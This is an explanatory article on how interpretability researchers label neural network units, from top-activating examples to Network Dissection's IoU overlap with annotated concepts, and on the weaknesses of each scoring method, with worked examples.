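# Labelling neural network units by their top-activating examples and by concept datasets

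## Units, activations and what a label claims

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list comes from the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and the last is the network's output, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training doesn't assign meanings to the numbers in between. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, try to assign them afterwards. They often pick one number, watch how it varies from input to input, and name it after whatever makes it large, with a label such as "this unit detects dogs".

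Researchers usually label a unit in one of two ways. They look at the few inputs that activate it most, or they compare its high activations with a dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues did in *Network Dissection* (2017). Either way, they infer a label from observed activations, and whether the evidence supports the label depends on what they take it to claim.

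### What counts as a unit

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network whose behaviour is described by a single number for each input, called the unit's activation. This definition excludes larger components such as attention heads, which output many numbers at once.

The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of numbers. Its value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, usually with negative results set to zero. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, many of the neurons that researchers label are in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022). Each of these neurons has one activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

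Image networks are often convolutional, which means that a small filter of weights slides across the picture, or across the output of the layer below, and produces a number at each position. The numbers from one filter form a channel, and the grid of these numbers is the channel's activation map. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13 positions, so each channel yields 169 activations per photograph. To rank whole photographs, a researcher has to reduce the map to one number, often its peak. Ranking by the peak favours photographs with a small, intense patch of activation, whereas ranking by the average would favour those with a weak response spread over the whole picture.

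A direction combines all the neurons of a layer using fixed weights. If h(x) is the list of the layer's activations on input x, and v is the list of weights, one per neuron, then the direction's activation is the weighted sum v · h(x). A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The last kind of unit is a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. The SAE turns h(x) into a much longer list, f(x) = ReLU(W h(x) + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds h(x) by adding up stored directions, each multiplied by its entry in f(x). Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt copy and non-zero entries in f(x), so that only a few entries are active on any input. Each entry of f(x) is an SAE feature, and the stored directions together are the dictionary.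 Researchers hope that these features match single concepts more often than neurons do.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of inputs, the probe dataset, through the network and record the activations. Suppose that six photographs give these peak activations for one channel of an image classifier:

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Spaniel lying on a lawn | 9.0 |
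| Terrier running across a lawn | 8.2 |
| Football on a pitch | 5.1 |
| Golf course | 4.6 |
| Greyhound on a sofa | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.0 |

The two highest activations belong to dogs, and anyone who saw only those two pictures would be inclined to write "dog" beside the unit.

### A habit from neuroscience

Neuroscientists were naming cells after what excites them long before deep networks existed. They placed an electrode next to a neuron in an animal's visual cortex, showed the animal shapes or pictures, and looked for the stimulus that made the cell fire most. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) attribute the traditional search to "a combination of intuition, insights from previous studies, and luck". In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found one such stimulus mostly by luck. They had been recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex for several hours when they inserted a glass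 slide with a black dot on it and the cell "went off like a machine gun", according to *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the moving line of shadow from the slide's edge, not to the dot.

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, also discovered by chance a stimulus that drove a monkey neuron, after light patterns had failed. They waved a hand at the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cut-outs, then ranked all their stimuli by the cell's response. They found no simple physical property that explained the ranking, but it matched the stimuli's similarity to the shadow of a monkey's hand. They added that this was similarity "for us".

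The search takes much less luck with an artificial network, because a computer can try every picture in a large collection. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through a classifier and displayed a channel's nine strongest activations next to the image patches that caused them. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated a single unit as an object detector, ranked about ten million image regions by its activation and displayed the top of the list. Zhou and colleagues then hired crowd workers to name the common theme of each unit's 60 strongest images. One of their networks had learned only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, from labels that named no objects, but the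 workers' answers still linked 15 units to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. In a second network, which had learned ImageNet's object classes, the answers linked 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage to dogs.

These studies had activations for every input, which no one recording from a monkey ever has, but they kept the custom of looking at the top few.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the usual reason for naming units, which is that understanding models better should help make them safer and more reliable, though they concede that this goal is vague and hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues had a more tangible use for the names. Once they had named the units of the scene classifier, they could use its inner layers to mark out lamps and beds in a photograph during the same pass that classified the scene.

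### Four claims in one sentence

A researcher who writes "this unit detects dogs" may mean any of the following:

1. The unit's strongest examples show dogs.
2. The unit is active on dogs and on little else.
3. The unit's activation tracks how dog-like the input is.
4. The network uses the unit to process dogs.

A display of top-activating examples shows only whether the first of these claims is true. Suppose the six photographs in the table belong to a collection of 10,000, in which the channel's nine strongest examples are all dogs on lawns. Suppose also that the channel responds to the texture of short grass close to the camera. People who photograph a lawn from close up are mostly photographing a pet, so the strongest examples do show dogs. But the channel is also active on the football pitch and the golf course, and barely active on the greyhound. Its activation doesn't track dog-likeness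 either, since a greyhound is as much a dog as a spaniel is, and if someone painted the spaniel out of its picture and left the lawn, the activation would stay near 9. Finally, if the later layers give this channel weight only when they compute the scores for "golf course" and "football pitch", the network does not use it to process dogs.

The example is invented but plausible. Zeiler and Fergus describe a channel whose nine top patches seemed to have little in common. When they traced the activations back through the network to the pixels, they found that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

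The claim that a unit is active on dogs and little else is about inputs in general, so testing it takes more than top examples. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a stricter version from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in which each unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tests the milder version on a unit labelled "airplane" in a scene classifier, using 1,000 random photographs of airplanes and 1,000 of other things, all new to the network. The unit's peak activation was much higher on the airplanes. This is good evidence of selectivity, but 1,000 random photographs of other things will include very few of any one thing, so the test could miss a second, rarer trigger.

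A neuron's label can predict responses that don't occur and miss others that do, as recordings from the human brain show. Researchers found the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in an epilepsy patient with implanted electrodes. It responded to different pictures of the actress, but according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, when Aniston was not in the picture.

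Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and any single name for such a unit is at best partly correct. Whether concepts count as unrelated depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) note that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They used the firing of monkey neurons to steer two image generators, one for textures and one for photograph-like objects. At one recording site the textures evolved into a brown curved surface and the objects into a bird-like creature on grass. Both drove the site about equally, and the same curve appeared in the bird's neck. Someone who labelled images only by the objects in them would have called that site polysemantic. But the evidence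 for shared local features is modest. The image regions that Wang and Ponce tied to the response agreed better within a site than between sites, but the median correlation was only 0.13 within a site, against roughly zero between sites. Some neurons may still respond to things that have nothing in common.

The claim that a unit's activation tracks how dog-like an input is does not follow from the unit's selectivity for dogs. A unit that gave 5.0 for every dog and nothing for anything else would be an excellent detector, but its activation would not measure degrees of dog-likeness. A unit that did measure them would be half active on wolves and foxes, and so would fail the test of being active on little else. The monkey-hand neuron came fairly close to a graded response, but it responded very little to a hand with its fingers pointing downward, which one would not expect from its name.

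A unit's role in a network depends on how its activation affects later layers and the output. Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square, and recorded both the activity of the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer and the probability of the correct class. In one photograph, the strongest channel responded to lettering on a car, while the classification depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on a dog. They explain that the classifier uses several channels at once. To find out what one unit contributes, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting its activation to zero and seeing how the output changes. Most labels are not based on such an experiment. Oikarinen and colleagues describe most existing explanations as input-based, meaning that they cover what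 activates a unit but not its effect on the rest of the network.

### From examples to a label

Suppose a researcher has looked at nine photographs of dogs and wants to conclude that the unit detects dogs, which is a stronger claim than that the nine photographs show dogs. That conclusion depends on six premises.

1. *The examples really share the concept.* Nine pictures of dogs on lawns have dogs in common, but also lawns, daylight and a low camera. The researcher has chosen one of these, perhaps because it is the one with a ready name.

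2. *Other inputs that contain the concept also activate the unit.* The top examples cannot show this, because a dog with a low activation never appears among them.

3. *Weaker activations mean the same as strong ones.* The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so a display of nine covers less than 0.02 per cent of them. In the table, an activation of 9 goes with a dog and an activation of 5 with a football.

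4. *Other data would suggest the same label.* Gross and colleagues called their own set of stimuli "impoverished". *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 human neurons that responded to exactly one picture, and points out that any of the unresponsive ones might have qualified too, had the experimenters shown its preferred concept. Language models raise the same difficulty. Vijayakumar summarises work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked for patterns in the ten top sentences of neurons in the language model BERT, repeated the exercise for the same neurons on other datasets, and called what they found an "interpretability illusion".

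5. *A random direction or an untrained network would not do as well.* If the top pictures for an arbitrary mixture of neurons look just as coherent, the coherence may come from the dataset, or from the viewer's talent for finding themes, and it is poor evidence that the network has learned to detect anything. Bau and colleagues took an earlier finding of this sort as their default assumption.

6. *The unit on display is typical of the units that the claim covers.* Zeiler and Fergus met this worry by displaying a random subset of channels. It is easy to go wrong here without any intent to flatter the result. Gross and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of their neurons responded to visual stimuli, and warned that the figure was probably too high: it often took less time to demonstrate a response than to establish that there was none, and they sometimes lost a cell before they could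 write it off as unresponsive.

How many of these premises a researcher needs depends on the claim. The claim that the strongest examples show dogs requires only that those examples share the concept. Selectivity also requires that other dogs activate the unit, that its weaker activations go with dogs too, and that all this holds on other data. A claim about tracking depends most on the weaker activations, where the differences of degree are. A claim that training produced the detector depends on the comparison with random directions and untrained networks, and a claim about "the units of this layer" depends on whether the unit is typical. Even all six premises together don't imply that the network uses the unit to process dogs, since they could all hold for a unit to which the later layers give no weight.

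## Labels read from the highest-activating examples

To label a unit from its strongest examples, a researcher runs the probe dataset through the network, reduces the unit's activations on each input to one number, and keeps the k inputs with the highest numbers. A person or a model then writes down what those inputs share. Most recent work also scores the label. The score may measure how well the label fits the inputs, or how well a reader who has only the label can predict when the unit is active.

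Published versions differ in how many top-activating inputs they use (k), who names the unit and how they score the label, and the scoring matters most. If the researcher scores a label on the same k inputs that suggested it, a high score shows only that those inputs share the concept.

### Human labellers

Zhou and colleagues paid crowd workers to name units from their 60 strongest images, each cropped to the part that affected the unit's activation. To find that part, they covered a random patch 11 pixels wide at about 5,000 positions in each image, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage of their scene network, the part averaged 72 pixels across, although the units' connections span 195 pixels. Cropping removes some of the ambiguity in the example of dogs on lawns, since a worker who sees only grass is unlikely to write "dog".

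Each worker then named the theme of the 60 cropped images in free words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues also included three images with strongly negative activations, and workers could not submit the form without marking these as misfits. This caught inattentive workers but did not test whether the theme could separate the unit's images from near misses, such as other vehicles for a unit labelled "car".

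The score was the share of images that the worker left unmarked. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent, a threshold that a unit could pass with 14 misfits among its 60 strongest images. Zhou and colleagues call this share precision, which can mislead. If one treats the label as a prediction of what the unit does, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept is the label's recall. Its precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that strongly activate the unit, which one cannot measure from the top examples alone.

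A worker who finds a theme in 60 images may still be unable to predict which new image will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested people's ability to make such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw images that activated a unit of an image classifier very strongly, next to images that activated it very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images optimised to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible.

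So such examples do carry information about a unit, but the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the unit's range, which makes the choice about as easy as it can be. Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of a photograph with a square, in two different places, and asked which placement changed the unit's activation more. People who had seen no examples were right 60 per cent of the time. Seeing top photographs or synthetic images raised this by only six or seven points, to about two-thirds. It seems that someone who has studied a unit's top examples can recognise another picture of the same sort, such as a dog on a lawn, without knowing which part of it the unit responds to.

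### Captions from fifteen images

Having people label every unit is slow, so Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a captioning model to imitate human labellers. They took about 20,000 units from seven vision networks and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most. On each image they marked the regions where the activation was in the unit's top 1 per cent. Three people per unit described what the marked regions had in common, and the model learned from the resulting 60,000 descriptions.

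A captioning model left to itself tends to produce safe, general phrases. The method, called MILAN, therefore searches for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of 15 marked images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe that set as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The constant λ, which sets how heavily the method penalises common phrases, is 0.2. Suppose that, for some unit, the model gives "animals" a probability of 0.2 and "grass near animals" a probability of 0.1, and that people use the first phrase for one unit in ten and the second for one in a thousand. Judged by p(d | E) alone, "animals" would win. With natural logarithms, the full formula gives it −1.15, against −0.92 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

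Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. On four networks, each left out of training in turn, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while Network Dissection, the concept-overlap method of Bau and colleagues, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN's errors included labelling one set of brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of the label for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

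The human descriptions came from people looking at the same 15 top-activating images, so a perfect BERTScore would mean that MILAN describes those images as a person would, but the person could still be wrong about the unit. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge this and present the comparison as a "sanity check" of the models inside MILAN.

### Matching the top hundred images to words

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) labelled units without human descriptions. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image. Oikarinen and Weng gave it the 20,000 most common English words and a set of unlabelled photographs, then looked for the word that best fitted the images that activated each unit most strongly.

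They averaged a unit's activation map to get one number per image, and ranked the images by it. The score of a word t is then

Σ log(1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t)

where the sum runs over the images x, and p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP gives the word for that image. The weight w(x) falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. The last term penalises words that would suit many units of the same layer, much as MILAN's does.

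An image that CLIP matches perfectly to the word leaves the sum unchanged. One that doesn't show the concept at all lowers it by about 6.2 at rank 1 and about 3.5 at rank 100, and there is no penalty from rank 101 onwards. The formula uses only the order of the images, so it treats a unit the same whether its hundredth image activates it almost as strongly as the first or only a tenth as strongly.

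Ignoring the rest of the dataset can improve the labels. When Oikarinen and Weng compared words with activations over all the images, using plain cosine similarity, the labels got much worse, probably because the many images that barely activate the unit outweighed the few that activate it strongly. They could measure this in a network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class and the right label is known. With the thousand ImageNet classes as candidate labels and ImageNet validation photographs as the probe dataset, cosine similarity found the right class for 15.9 per cent of units and the formula above found it for 95 per cent.

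That 95 per cent is close to a best case. Training forces a final-layer unit to respond to its class, so the images that activate it most strongly will nearly all show that class. Hidden units are not trained to respond to a particular class, and there is no known answer to check their labels against, so Oikarinen and Weng had to ask people. Crowd workers rated how well each label fit a unit's ten highest-activating images on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over up to 200 random units in each of ten layers was 3.57. Labels drawn at random from the vocabulary still averaged 2.61, which was more than Oikarinen and Weng had expected. The difference is less than one point, and it reflects only how well the labels fit ten images per unit.

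The individual mistakes support the concern about examples that share several properties. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "underwater", as human annotators had, when it was probably responding to blue. It labelled another "zebra" when the unit was probably detecting stripes.

### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the naming and the scoring for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 307,200 feed-forward neurons. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that contained its highest activations, with the activation on each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

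They scored the explanation by a method they call simulation. GPT-4 receives the explanation and a text, but not the true activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's true activations on "the dog chased the ball" are 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the explanation "dogs" leads GPT-4 to predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction missed the activation on "chased" and exaggerated the one on "dog", because correlation ignores overall scale and here depends mostly on the large peak on "dog", which GPT-4 put on the right token.

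Random text alone would often be useless for this test. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out that neurons tend to activate rarely, and an excerpt in which the neuron is inactive gives the simulation nothing to match. Researchers therefore usually score labels on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which inflates the scores of broad labels. Bau Lab also mentions the worry that an explanation might let another model predict the neuron's activations through a code that people cannot read. Bills and colleagues checked that people also prefer the explanations that score well.

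OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter announcement of the same work, reports that more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, have explanations that scored at least 0.8. It adds that the "vast majority" of the explanations score poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. According to a secondary count, which the announcement does not include, 5,203 neurons (1.7 per cent) have explanations that capture more than half of the variance in activation. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, so the two counts are compatible.

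A low score can have several causes, so the scores don't show that almost all of GPT-2 XL's neurons lack a describable meaning. The neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have failed to find one that exists, or GPT-4 may have found the right description but simulated the neuron badly from it. OpenAI found that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. So at least part of the shortfall came from GPT-4's explanations.

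The high scores need as much caution. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each of the same GPT-4 explanations as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They also tested whether the neuron causally affects how the model processes the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind that the explanations implied. An explanation can evidently have a correlation of 0.8 on selected excerpts and still fail both tests.

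### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, and sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that simulation is more detailed than SAE features require. Such a feature is zero on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active captures most of its variation, even without predicting how strongly. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts where the feature is active from texts where it isn't.

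The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between markers and their activations listed underneath. In most experiments, the excerpts come from the whole range of the feature's activations, not just the top. A second model, the scorer, then uses the label in one of two tests.

In detection, the scorer sees plain excerpts, five at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each according to whether it fits the label. The score is the share of correct answers over 100 excerpts on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is not. The active ones include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones. The invented results below show how two labels might do:

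| | Active excerpts marked 1 (of 100) | Inactive excerpts marked 1 (of 100) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 80 | 30 | (80 + 70) / 200 = 0.75 |
| Label B | 55 | 5 | (55 + 95) / 200 = 0.75 |

Labels A and B have the same score but opposite faults. Label A covers many inputs that don't activate the feature, while label B misses almost half of those that do. Anyone using a label needs to know which fault it has, and can't tell from the score alone.

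The even split between active and inactive excerpts also makes both labels look better than they would on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of their data. If a feature is active on one excerpt in a thousand, 100 out of 100,000 excerpts activate it. Label A would pick out 80 of those, along with 29,970 excerpts that don't activate the feature, so only about one in 375 of the excerpts that fit the label would activate it. Label B would do better, at about one in 90. A label with a detection score of 0.75 therefore carries information about the feature, but a text that matches the label may not activate it.

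In fuzzing, the scorer is given excerpts with some tokens marked. In some excerpts the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active, and in others they are the wrong ones. The scorer judges whether every marked token in an excerpt fits the label, and the score is again the share of correct answers. Fuzzing therefore tests whether the label identifies the right words, while detection tests whether it identifies the right kind of passage.

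A label can do well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but 0.43 on detection, because the label said too little about which passages activate the feature. Another feature, labelled as web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish links from other text but couldn't predict which part of a link would activate the feature.

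For a dictionary of 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels from other features scored 0.51 on both, about the same as guessing. Neurons did much worse than SAE features, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median scores for neurons were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for features from an SAE trained on the same model.

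*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports similar medians for its features, 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, and takes them as a sign that most of the labels are faithful. That seems generous, since a scorer at 0.75 is wrong about one excerpt in four, and random guessing would be wrong about one in two.

Paulo and colleagues asked people to judge how well 81 labels described their features in particular excerpts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these judgements, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, may be too coarse to reward a better label. When people wrote labels for 100 features, their labels scored about the same as Llama's on detection and fuzzing but higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29. Scores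 also depend on the model that does the scoring. Given the same labels, a smaller Llama model produced lower detection and fuzzing scores than the 70B version.

Cost still pushes researchers towards the cheaper tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200, while testing those labels costs about $5,900 with detection and at least $36,000 with simulation, using the same scoring model.

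The inactive excerpts are the weakest part of both tests. They are drawn at random, so they rarely contain the word on which a feature is active. A label that names only the word can therefore score well, even if the feature responds to the word only in one particular context. In a post on these scoring methods, EleutherAI, the research group where most of Paulo's team work, suggests making harder inactive examples from active excerpts, for instance by replacing the active token with a synonym that leaves the feature inactive. The post also describes a test in which a model writes new texts to fit the label, and the score is the number of texts that activate the feature. This comes closer to testing whether the concept is enough to activate the unit, although the model may not write some of the texts that would.

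A unit can score low on any of these tests and still be describable. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that scored only 0.6 on detection and had no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. When they artificially raised its activation, the model began to produce words about reputation.

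## Labels from overlap with annotated concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a set of concepts, whereas the methods described so far start from a unit's strongest examples and look for words that describe them. It uses photographs in which people have already marked where each concept appears, and it labels the unit with the concept whose marked regions best match the regions where the unit is highly active. Nobody has to find a theme in the examples, and a photograph of a dog that leaves the unit inactive counts against the label "dog".

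### Broden and the algorithm

Bau and colleagues built a probe dataset called Broden by combining five existing image collections. They merged synonyms, so that each concept is an English word, and dropped concepts with fewer than ten images. People had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

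| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | A program |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Broden has 1,197 concepts. The category totals add up to more than that, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The sampling is very uneven. The average colour appears in about 1,500 times as many images as the average scene, and a unit's score for a scene such as "bullring" may be based on a few dozen photographs.

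The algorithm labels a unit as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and set the unit's activation cut-off at the value that 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, interpolating between its values, and mark the pixels that reach the cut-off as active.
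4. Compute the overlap between the active pixels and the pixels of each concept.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap if that overlap exceeds 0.04, and otherwise leave the unit unlabelled.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For unit k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where M(x) is the set of pixels in image x on which unit k is active, L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with c, and the bars count pixels. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that its units received as labels, and call this the number of unique detectors. The 0.5 per cent and the 0.04 are both conventions, and other values would produce other labels.

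The sums leave out images that have no label in the same category as c, because nobody checked those images for such concepts. The algorithm therefore ranks concepts by scores that can come from different images. For example, a unit's score for the texture "chequered" comes only from the texture collection, while its score for the object "window" comes from other photographs.

Suppose a unit responds to short grass, its cut-off is 5.5, and a photograph has only 16 pixels. The table shows each pixel's label and enlarged activation, with active pixels in bold.

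| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | sky 0 | sky 0 | sky 0 | sky 0 |
| Row 2 | grass 3 | **dog 6** | **dog 7** | grass 4 |
| Row 3 | **grass 6** | **dog 8** | **dog 9** | **grass 7** |
| Row 4 | **grass 6** | **grass 8** | **grass 7** | grass 5 |

The unit is active on nine pixels. All four dog pixels are among them, so the intersection for "dog" is 4, the union is 9, and the IoU is 0.44. Five of the eight grass pixels are active, so "grass" has an intersection of 5, a union of 12, and an IoU of 0.42. On this photograph alone, the unit would get the label "dog".

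Suppose the collection also includes a photograph of a golf course with ten grass pixels and no dog, and the unit is active on three of the grass pixels and nowhere else. The algorithm adds up the counts from both photographs before it divides. The score for "dog" falls to 4/12, or 0.33, and the score for "grass" falls only to 8/22, or 0.36, so the label changes to "grass". The label would stay "dog" if every photograph of grass in the collection also had a dog in it.

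### The check against human labels

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human labels for units in AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in more detail. The human labels came from the 2014 crowd-worker study, which had three phrases for each unit. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units whose phrase they accepted counted as interpretable.

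For each interpretable unit, raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Raters saw the human phrases and Network Dissection's labels in random order, without knowing which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human labels rated descriptive | Network Dissection's labels rated descriptive |
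|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71 per cent for conv5 is a share of the 194 interpretable units, not of all 256. It amounts to about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the layer. The check did not cover the 62 units outside the interpretable set. In conv1, the same calculation gives about 21 units out of 96.

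The comparison favours the human phrases, because each had already passed one vote before its unit entered the test. In conv5, 9 per cent of them failed the second vote, which suggests how much raters disagree with one another, so 91 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a competing score. The gap also depends on the kind of concept. On conv5 units that detect objects, raters accepted 75 per cent of Network Dissection's labels and 90 per cent of the human ones. On texture units, the figures were 39 and 96 per cent. On the 21 scene units, raters accepted slightly more of Network Dissection's labels than of the human ones, at 86 against 81 per cent. Sometimes the two labels differ but describe the same pattern. For instance, people called one conv4 unit "horizontal lines", and Network Dissection called it "crosswalk".

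A more serious limit is that the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most. A yes vote shows that the label fits those images, which is the weakest claim one can make for a label. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, make a similar objection to human studies of labels in general, since the most activating images may not represent what the unit does overall. The no votes are also weaker evidence, because Network Dissection chooses a label by its overlap with every active region in Broden, and raters may have rejected some labels that fit those regions better than they fit the top 15 images.

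### What the method added to inspection by eye

Network Dissection can label units that nobody would have had time to examine. Labelling all 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, takes no more human effort than labelling one.

The procedure is also repeatable, since the same network, images and settings always give the same labels. Zhou and colleagues could therefore follow single units through training without the risk that a label changed only because a different person assigned it. One unit in a scene network already matched "snowy mountain" at iteration 2,446, although most object detectors appeared only after about iteration 10,000. Another unit detected white dogs in a network trained on ImageNet, then came to detect waterfalls after further training on scenes.

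The third gain is a count of unique detectors, which researchers can compare across networks. Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units in the layer. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more unique detectors, though the network classified scenes about as well as before. The count therefore depends partly on how many units a layer has, so comparisons within one architecture are easier to interpret. AlexNet-type networks trained without human labels, for example to put video frames in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contains no colour.

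The IoU can also correct a mistaken impression from top examples. In an experiment on random mixtures of units, the top patches for one mixture consistently seemed to show heads, but its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Logical combinations of concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit a single concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts from the ADE part of Broden. They labelled one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The algorithm computes the IoU as before, but counts a pixel as labelled only if it satisfies the whole formula.

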